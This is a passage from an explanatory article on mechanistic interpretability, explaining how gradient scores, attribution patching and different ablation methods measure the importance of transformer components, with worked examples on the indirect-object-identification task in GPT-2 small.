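# Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency: what measures of component importance in neural networks mean

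## What can it mean to call a part of a neural network important?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does some job well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies how the network should do the job, and the finished weights aren't labelled with what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its behaviour, using the weights and the numbers the network computes as it runs. A network has thousands or millions of internal parts, and much of this work starts with a search for the few that matter to one behaviour. Researchers call these parts important.

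Researchers use "important" to describe the results of several different tests. They may change a part slightly and measure how the output changes, delete the part, or measure only what it adds to the answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied two of these tests to every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They expected the scores to correlate, but outside the late layers they mostly did not.

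### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They differ from one text to the next, while the weights, which are set during training, stay fixed afterward.

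The standard picture of what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position there is a running sum, the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector. Each layer takes the sum as input ("reads" it, in the usual jargon), computes something, and adds ("writes") the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express the stream after layer $\ell$ as

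$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the two halves of each layer have added. What one layer has written stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

The attention half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current position's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so an experimenter can separate one head's contribution from the rest.

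The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) is the other half, and it works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it much longer, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so many researchers prefer to study directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many activations. The general term for all of these is component, meaning any internal part whose output an experimenter can read and overwrite.

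After the last layer, the network multiplies the final sum by the unembedding matrix. This produces a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a raw score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

### A test sentence

Experiments need a behaviour simple enough to define precisely. The best-studied one is probably indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object. The right answer is the name that has occurred only once. Researchers still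 use the task on newer models, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes it as one of four tasks in a benchmark for interpretability methods.

Running the network on this sentence alone does little to locate the rule, because many components are active and most have to do with the text being English or with a name being a likely next word. Researchers therefore pair the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, with a nearly identical corrupted prompt, which does not. Changing the second "John" to "Alice", for example, leaves no repeated name for the rule to act on. A component that gives the same output on both prompts cannot explain why the two answers differ.

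Which components the comparison can find depends on how the sentence is changed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss several changes to this sentence. Turning the second "John" into "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and comparing the two versions reveals components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. It will miss a component that only detects that some name has repeated, because a name repeats in both versions. Using three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob … Charlie", reveals the widest range of components. Mueller and colleagues point out that swapping in a random name can even change the task, because the network then has to prefer the right name to a random one, which is easier than producing the right name.

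### Overwriting one activation

With a pair of prompts chosen, the experimenter runs the network until component $A$ has produced its output, replaces that output with some chosen value $a$, and lets the network compute the rest from there. Interpretability researchers write this intervention as $do(A = a)$, a notation they took from the theory of causation.

In a toy network with input $x = 1$, let $A = 2x$, $B = A + x$ and the output $Y = A + B$, so that $A = 2$, $B = 3$ and $Y = 5$. The intervention $do(A = 0)$ replaces the equation for $A$ with the constant 0 and leaves the input and the other equations unchanged, so $B = 1$ and $Y = 1$. Setting the input to 0 would also make $A$ equal to 0, but then $Y$ would be 0. The intervention removes only the part of the input's effect on $Y$ that runs through $A$.

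In a real network, the value $a$ might be zero, the component's average over many texts, or its activation on the corrupted prompt. One can also do the reverse, running the network on the corrupted prompt and inserting the component's activation from the clean prompt.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast the study of neural networks with the study of weather, brains and economies. An economist cannot replay last year with only one interest rate changed. Someone studying a network can run this kind of experiment repeatedly, because every equation is known and every intermediate number can be inspected and changed. Geiger and colleagues note that, in one sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, though billions of multiplications are not an explanation that a person can follow.

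If two groups disagree over whether a head matters for IOI, they have usually asked different questions about the same network or scored its answers differently. In medicine, a hidden common cause might explain such a disagreement, but it does not here. Given the same weights and prompts, each group can reproduce the other's numbers.

### Why the logit difference is the usual yardstick

The output of a language model is a list of tens of thousands of logits, and an experiment needs one number. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For IOI,

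$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \log\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})},$$

since the softmax total is the same for both names and cancels. So does anything that raises both names equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that boosts every name in the vocabulary. Such a head makes "Mary" more probable, but it has no part in choosing Mary over John, and the logit difference leaves it out.

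The other attraction is additivity. Write $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ for the two names' vectors in the unembedding, $c_i$ for what component $i$ has written at the last position, and $\sigma$ for the factor by which a final normalisation step rescales the stream. Constants aside,

$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_i \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

Each component has its own term. The formula is only roughly linear because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so McGrath and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at its value from the original run. A component also acts through later components, which can respond to it in very non-linear ways.

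Probability and accuracy lack this property. Suppose that some component always adds 2 to the logit difference, and, for simplicity, that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. How much credit the component gets then depends on where the network stood before:

| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Preferred name |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 0.7% to 4.7% | John, still John |
| −1 to +1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | John, then Mary |
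| +1 to +3 | 73.1% to 95.3% | Mary, still Mary |
| +4 to +6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | Mary, still Mary |

A probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when the logit difference does. Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero, so all the credit goes to whichever component happens to push it across.

The choice also affects how well a whole model appears to perform. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, with most of the rest going to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Mueller and colleagues, using their own set of sentences, report 92% for GPT-2 small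 and 71% for the far larger Llama-3.1 8B. Llama may still be as good at telling the names apart, because a sentence that stops at "to" has other sensible continuations.

Probability can also fail to reveal components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts with three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer fell to about 0.0005, which is too low for any component to reduce it noticeably. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right answer, and both showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability.

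Researchers usually rescale the logit difference (LD) when they put a clean activation into a corrupted run:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means that the intervention left the corrupted result unchanged, and 1 means that it restored the clean result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this measure as standard practice. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can rise just because the wrong answer's logit falls. For example, if the corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, the difference might be −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one. An intervention that damages the network so that both names become equally likely would then give a difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.5, which looks like partial success. Checking the two logits separately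 reveals the problem.

### Five questions under one word

Most uses of "important" in this field come down to one of five questions about a component:

1. Does the output move if someone nudges the component's activation slightly (its gradient score)?
2. Does the behaviour fail, or weaken, without the component's normal contribution (its necessity)?
3. Does the component itself write the answer into the residual stream, rather than acting through later components (its direct effect)?
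4. Is the component's clean activation enough to bring the behaviour back in a corrupted run (its restoration sufficiency)?
5. What is the component's share of the result when the parts interact, so that its effect depends on which others are working (its Shapley value)?

Recent papers often report two of these together. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compares the size of a gradient, which measures sensitivity, with the accuracy lost when a component's output is removed, which measures necessity. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) perturbed attention heads and recorded how later parts of the network responded, which they call influence. They also replaced the same heads' outputs with averages and recorded the loss in logit difference, which they call importance. When they changed the task instruction but kept the facts in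 the prompt fixed, the vector of influence scores turned through a larger angle than the vector of importance scores in all four models they compared. The difference was 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B but less than one degree in Falcon-H1-7B. The contrast is weaker than these angles suggest, because a single late site supplied at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length, and a vector dominated by one entry can hardly change direction.

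The question about shares arises because components' effects do not simply add up. Two components may each compensate for the loss of the other, or be useful only together. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 50 groups of 100 neurons, the effect of ablating a whole group had the opposite sign to the sum of its members' separate effects 90% of the time. The typical single-neuron effect was smaller than the rounding noise in the measurement, so the separate figures are not very reliable, which is a good reason not to add them up.

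*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) defines a piece of the weights as causally unimportant if, ideally, ablating it along with any combination of other unimportant pieces leaves the output unchanged. A large model has too many combinations to check, so the test uses random combinations and ones chosen to change the output as much as possible.

### What every score depends on

Whichever question a researcher has in mind, the score needs three further choices. For the question about necessity one can write it as

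$$I(A) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[m(x) - m\big(x \mid do(A = a_x)\big)\Big],$$

with $D$ the set of prompts, $m$ the output metric and $a_x$ the replacement value for prompt $x$. The other questions need different formulas but the same ingredients. A plain gradient might seem to escape the last one, but it too compares the activation with another value, one that lies vanishingly close by.

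A component's measured importance can depend heavily on how the prompt is corrupted. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that complete facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the prompt either by naming a different landmark or by adding random noise to the landmark's vector. The peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping words instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still lists it as an open challenge that a component's apparent responsibility often depends on the data used for the intervention.

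However, different scores on different prompts do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five models for the circuit (the subset of components and connections) behind a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The structure of the 75 circuits they extracted varied with token frequency, but circuits from one frequency band worked about as well on the others. The researchers also warn that, for the same model and task, the circuit found can depend on whether activations are replaced with zeros, averages or values from another prompt.

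## What does a gradient score say about a component?

A gradient measures local sensitivity. The gradient of an output metric $m$ with respect to an activation $A$ is the rate at which $m$ changes when an experimenter nudges $A$ very slightly and lets every later part of the network react:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial A} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{m(x \mid do(A = a + \epsilon)) - m(x)}{\epsilon},$$

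where $a$ is the value that $A$ takes on prompt $x$. Take the toy network from before, with $x = 1$, $A = 2x$, $B = A + x$ and $Y = A + B$. Raising $A$ from 2 to 2.01 raises $B$ from 3 to 3.01 and $Y$ from 5 to 5.02, so the gradient is 2. Half of it comes from $A$'s own term in $Y$ and half from the reaction of $B$. If $A$ is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the gradient is a vector of the same length, and its dot product with a small change in $A$ gives the change in $m$.

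Gradients take little computation. The software that trains networks starts at the output and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. One such backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network and takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs.

Raw gradients are hard to compare between components because their size depends on the scale of the activation. If we multiply a neuron's output by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the gradient with respect to that output is a tenth of what it was.

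### From a nudge to a full swap

Multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation between two prompts removes the dependence on scale, since the change grows tenfold when the gradient shrinks tenfold. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed this product as a fast substitute for activation patching, which means overwriting an activation with its value from the other prompt. The attribution patching score is

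$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\right|_{\text{corrupted run}}.$$

The formula multiplies the slope at the starting point by the change in the component's value, which gives the exact effect if the slope stays the same all the way to the new value. The slope is constant in the toy network because the network is linear. Moving $A$ from 2 to 0 should change $Y$ by $2 \times (-2) = -4$, and the real intervention lowers $Y$ from 5 to 1. A transformer is not linear, so the product is only a linear estimate of the effect.

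Attribution patching approximates activation patching with far less computing. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, while attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold reduction in computing for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Activation patching would need even more runs to score individual neurons. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 2022 model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*.

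The run that supplies the gradient determines which experiment the score approximates. Nanda's formula takes the gradient from the corrupted run, so it estimates the effect of denoising, which means putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient from the clean run and multiply it by the change from the clean activation to the corrupted one. Their score estimates the effect of noising, which means putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean one was needed.

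These two gradients can be very different, because the activation starts from a different value in each run and every other component is processing a different prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the gradient from the corrupted run because its scores are meant to approximate the effect of patching clean activations into that run. The quality of the approximation can also depend on the direction of patching. Kramár and colleagues checked an improved version of their score on IOI prompts in Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. They found that the score's ranking of components agreed notably less well with measured denoising effects than with noising effects, and had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

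### Flat slopes and steep ones

The straight-line guess fails badly when the response to an activation levels off, or saturates. For example, the sigmoid function $\sigma(A) = 1/(1+e^{-A})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steep around $A = 0$ and almost flat when $A$ is large.

Suppose that the logit difference is $10\,\sigma(A) - 6$. On the clean prompt $A$ is 10, so the logit difference is 4.0 and the network prefers the right answer. On the corrupted prompt $A$ is 0. Putting that value into the clean run gives a logit difference of −1.0, which flips the answer. The swap is worth 5.0, but the estimate depends on where one takes the slope:

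| Gradient taken at | Gradient | Estimated size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| $A = 10$ (clean) | 0.00045 | 0.0045 |
| $A = 5$ (halfway) | 0.066 | 0.66 |
| $A = 0$ (corrupted) | 2.5 | 25 |
| Actual swap | | 5.0 |

The clean-run estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,100, and a ranking based on it would put a decisive component near the bottom. The corrupted-run estimate is five times too large. All three gradients are still correct as gradients; at $A = 10$, for example, a small change has almost no effect.

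Attention weights saturate in the same way. A head computes its attention weights by applying a softmax to one score per position. If only one score varies, its weight is a sigmoid function of that score, so a weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the score. *Whose Effect Is It?* approximates the rise in score needed to make a small weight $\alpha$ large as $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, that is about 6.9, and the gradient at the original score gives little indication of the effect of such a large rise.

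In the reverse case, the gradient is steep but the activation is the same on both prompts. If $C$ is 2 on both prompts and the logit difference rises by 4 for each unit of $C$, the gradient is 4 but the change in $C$ is 0, so the attribution patching score is 0. This is correct for a swap in either direction, since the swap would replace 2 with 2. Setting $C$ to zero, however, would lower the logit difference by 8.

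IOI prompts contain many such activations. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the second "John", all activations at earlier positions are identical, because information only moves forward through the text. Everything the network computes over "John and Mary went to the store" therefore gets a score of 0, however large the gradient is, even though the network could hardly answer "Mary" without those words. The raw gradient at these positions instead indicates whether a small disturbance there would change the answer.

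### Two positions that carry the same value

In the sigmoid example, making the swap would reveal that the gradient was misleading, but sometimes that check fails too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$. If the first position's score is removed, the softmax shifts all the weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score doesn't change the output either. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

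The gradient is zero for the same reason. Write $z$ for the output, $q_j$ for the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ for its weight and $g_j$ for the gradient of $z$ with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial q_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

For the first position, the gradient is $0.5 \times [0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)] = 0$. Raising the score adds weight to the first position and takes the same amount from the second, so the two changes cancel. As a result, earlier components that help set these scores get low gradients, even if the head would fail without them.

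Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They compare it to a firing squad of two soldiers whose shots would each be fatal. Stopping one soldier does not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither is responsible. They searched the most influential 1% of attention weights in several models and found the pattern in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. The pattern is clearly common, but the exact counts mean little because they depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose to obtain a countable set of cases.

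Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass so that the result approximates the effect of altering several attention scores together. It averaged 2.13 on the circuit-finding part of the MIB benchmark, where higher is better, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method that had results on every task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, however, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared GIM's scores with the measured effects of swapping one component at a time. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, which is roughly what one should expect of a score designed for joint changes. Edin and colleagues say that whether to measure a joint or a single effect depends on the causal question.

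### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between the two activations:

$$\text{IG} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\right|_{A \,=\, a_{\text{corrupted}} + t\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})} dt.$$

In practice, one averages the gradient at a few points. For the sigmoid above, the gradients at $A = 1, 3, 5, 7$ and $9$ average 0.499. Multiplied by the distance of 10, that gives 4.99, almost exactly the true effect of 5.0. If only this component moves, the exact average multiplied by the distance equals the effect of the full swap, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The averaged score therefore measures a finite effect rather than local sensitivity, and it is slower to compute than the swap itself. It also takes a lot of compute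 because each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang put the compute for models of 8 billion parameters or more at about 25 GPU-days per task, with ten points per path.

To save compute, circuit researchers usually move the whole input from one prompt to the other in small steps and average every component's gradient along that shared path. The other components' activations also change along the path, so even an exact average may not equal the effect of swapping one component alone.

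The average also depends on where the sampled points fall. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined a connection between two components on IOI prompts and found that the gradient stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Those gradients are accurate, since the output does not change there, but with only five sampled points, few fall where it does. Their method uses a curved path instead, choosing each step by how fast it moves the network's output towards its output for the corrupted activation.

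They then kept the top-scoring 2.5% of connections in GPT-2 small, set the rest to their corrupted values, and measured how much of the full model's IOI performance remained. The connections chosen using a single gradient each kept 56.9% of it, those chosen using averages along the straight path kept 62.4%, and those chosen using the bent path kept 80.1%. On a simpler task, completing a year with a later one, all three methods scored above 96%. The bent path took 233 seconds on IOI, while the single gradient took 13. These figures describe whole circuits, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate each score is.

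### Screening, then measuring

Most researchers who use gradient scores need them only to produce a short list of components to test, so the scores don't have to be accurate. In their 2024 work, Kramár and colleagues ranked components by attribution patching and then measured the true effects, starting with the highest-ranked. A score that is too high wastes one run, but a component whose score is too low may never be tested, so false negatives matter most.

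In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, they traced many false negatives to saturated attention. Others seemed to come from cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.1. Of the three worst cases among neurons, two fit this account, with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect routes. Their revised method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and averages scores from several backward passes, each of which leaves out one layer. They also patched random groups of the components they had not checked, which puts a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect they missed.

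Later work has found large errors in plain attribution patching. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. Nanda had already warned that the approximation is poor for big activations, such as the whole residual stream, and better for the outputs of single heads. But it can also be wrong for single heads. Zhang and Wang report that a GPT-2 small head that helps to detect the repeated name ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, so keeping only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have excluded it. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most influential components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects.

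The errors in gradient scores tend to be concentrated in a few components, so it is practical to screen with gradients, which takes little compute, and then measure effects exactly. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

A high score is therefore a good reason to run the real intervention, but it does not show that the behaviour depends on the component. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found high scores for backup heads, which take over when another head fails, even though a full swap changed little. A partial swap had a large effect, which the rest of the swap cancelled out. A low score is only weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, especially if saturation is likely.

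Once a scale for comparing activations is chosen, the raw gradient shows exactly which activation's slight change would affect the network's answer most, with no further check needed. To claim that a behaviour depends on a component, a researcher has to remove the component's contribution and run the network again.

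## What does removing a component show, and what should replace it?

To remove a component's contribution, researchers overwrite its output with a value meant to carry no information about the task. This is ablation. The resulting change in the output metric $m$ is the total effect:

$$\text{TE}(A) = m(x \mid do(A = a)) - m(x),$$

where $a$ is the replacement and $m(x)$ is the result of the untouched run. If $m$ is the logit difference, a negative total effect means that the component was helping.

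The effect is "total" because every later part can change in response, as $B$ could in the toy network. In a real network, these changes can add to the damage or offset some of it (self-repair).

A large drop in performance shows that the component's normal contribution is necessary for the network to do as well on these prompts with all the other components in place. It does not show that the component could produce the behaviour alone. A small drop does not show that the component normally contributes nothing, since another part may have compensated for the loss.

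### Four replacements

Later layers need something to read, so an experimenter cannot just leave a gap. Four replacements are common:

| Method | Value put in place of $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of $A$ over many prompts |
| Resample ablation | $A(x')$, the component's value on another prompt drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that gives the lowest expected loss |

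None of these values depends on the current prompt, so each method removes everything the component carried about it. They differ in what they leave behind. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, split an activation into two parts:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part specific to this input. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, and resampling swaps it for the $\delta$ of an unrelated prompt.

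Suppose that a network's preference for "Mary" over "John" is the product $B \times S$. $B$ is 2 on every prompt. $S$ is 1.5 when Mary is the right answer and −1.5 when John is, and the two cases are equally common. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name is then always 3. After an ablation it becomes:

| Replacement | $B$ ablated | $S$ ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 |

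By zero ablation the two components are equally important, while by mean ablation $B$ does not matter. Both results are correct, because the network cannot answer without $B$, but $B$ carries no information about which name is right.

Resampling $S$ leaves the logit difference at 3 half the time and flips it to −3 the other half. The average is 0, the same as with mean ablation, but the network now strongly favors the wrong name on half the prompts instead of giving both names equal probability on all of them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, distinguishes the two methods. If the two names are the only possible answers, mean ablation moves the output 0.50 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) from the original on average, and resampling moves it 1.36. Both methods delete the same information, and the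 extra 0.86 nats come from the false information that resampling inserts.

The decomposition predicts that zero and mean ablation will agree when the average activation is close to zero, and some evidence supports this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the units that respond most to grammatical errors in seven models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, the average activations were close to zero, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero. The disagreement in GPT-2 matters because many of the field's best-known results come from that model.

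How much the choice of replacement matters also depends on the claim. *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small matters most for recalling facts under both methods, although the size of its effect changes. Finer rankings are less stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well the effects of single ablations identify GPT-2 small's backup heads on IOI, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with averages.

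### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a way to choose between replacements, based on how well the model could have done on the task without the component. An ablation can hurt performance by deleting information that later parts of the network needed. It can also hurt performance by "spoofing", which means inserting information that makes the network treat the prompt as a different one or that conflicts with what the other components carry. Only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance, so Li and Janson look for the replacement that spoofs least.

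Their answer is the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x \mid do(A = a)),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's original prediction and $L$ is the KL divergence from it. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage. A randomly drawn replacement is a mixture of constants, and since none of them beats the best one, the mixture cannot either. The mean itself is the best constant if everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared error. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

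Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does less damage by construction, but the size of the gap shows that most of the damage the older methods measured on this task came from the replacement.

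The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a copy of the prompt with random names and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The method has limits, some of which Li and Janson point out. If a component always carries strong and exact information, there may be no neutral value for it. A fitted constant might also activate a mechanism that the network does not normally use, though they think this unlikely for a complex task. Optimal ablation also assigns no importance to a constant contribution. In the example above, the best constant for $B$ is 2, so $B$ would score zero.

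### Lost information or a strange input?

A common objection to zero ablation is that a head's output was probably never exactly zero during training. Later layers learned to process the values that did occur, and they may behave erratically on others. The drop in performance could then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information. Mean ablation only partly avoids this problem. In the example, the mean of $S$ is 0, a value that $S$ never takes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both methods can make a neuron's function hard to tell apart from such artefacts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally recommend activations from a matched prompt over either.

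One check is whether removing a component also lowers performance on other tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, zeroing the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to one domain lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on that domain's tasks and by 0.7 points on tasks from other domains. If strange activations had broken the whole network, the other tasks should have suffered as well. The result does not rule out a narrower artefact, in which the zeros disrupt only the later parts of the network that serve the domain.

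Li and Janson argue that the objection is too broad when it concerns internal components. A neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that is new to the model. They think the replacement should be judged by whether it misleads later computation. They also consider training a network with dropout, which zeroes random parts during training, so that later layers learn to treat a zero as "no information". But this produces a different network, and dropout encourages it to spread each computation over many redundant parts, which makes the network harder to interpret.

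Another reply is that researchers sometimes want to know the effect of complete removal. Park and colleagues wanted to know how switching off a group of heads entirely affects a reasoning model's benchmark scores. A meaningful average was also hard to define, because their mathematics problems differ in length and content, and a head may do different things at different stages of a solution. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they replaced the outputs of five heads with averages. Accuracy on a set of competition problems (AMC) fell from about 60% to about 50%, whether the heads were linked to reasoning or came from the base model's circuit. They therefore used zeros, and they interpret a large drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

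That is a fair defence of the question, but their results also show that the test is imprecise. In the same model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to 0, including three on which the model had scored between 26% and 67%. A model that gets everything wrong has probably broken down in general, so we can't learn from the experiment which ability the heads supported. Zeroing the other two groups of heads did have different effects on AMC, but removing the base-model heads lowered the score more (from 66.2% to 53.0%) than removing the reasoning heads did (to 59.0%).

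### An audit of head ablation

Ablations can also go wrong because the code doesn't do what it is meant to do. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code for zeroing attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove single heads.

The cause was the position of the hook, the piece of code that intercepts an activation. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector and multiplies it by a projection matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. The hook zeroed 64 numbers after this multiplication instead of before it. Suppose there are two heads with outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the projection turns them into $(z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$. Removing head 1 should give $(z_2,\; -z_2)$. Zeroing the first entry after the projection gives $(0,\; z_1 - z_2)$, which still contains head 1's output and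 has lost part of head 2's.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code runs without an error and produces a plausible ranking, so a researcher would see no sign of the mistake in the output.

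The audit also shows a problem with using accuracy as a metric. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of a set of addition problems. Removing a component therefore could not lower accuracy on addition, and it could make the model less confident on copying without changing accuracy. Huang used the log-probability of the right answer instead.

Even a correct ablation with a good metric needs a comparison, because removing any part of a network may do some harm. The usual solution is a matched random control, in which the researcher ablates randomly chosen components of the same number and kind. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds this into its definition of necessity:

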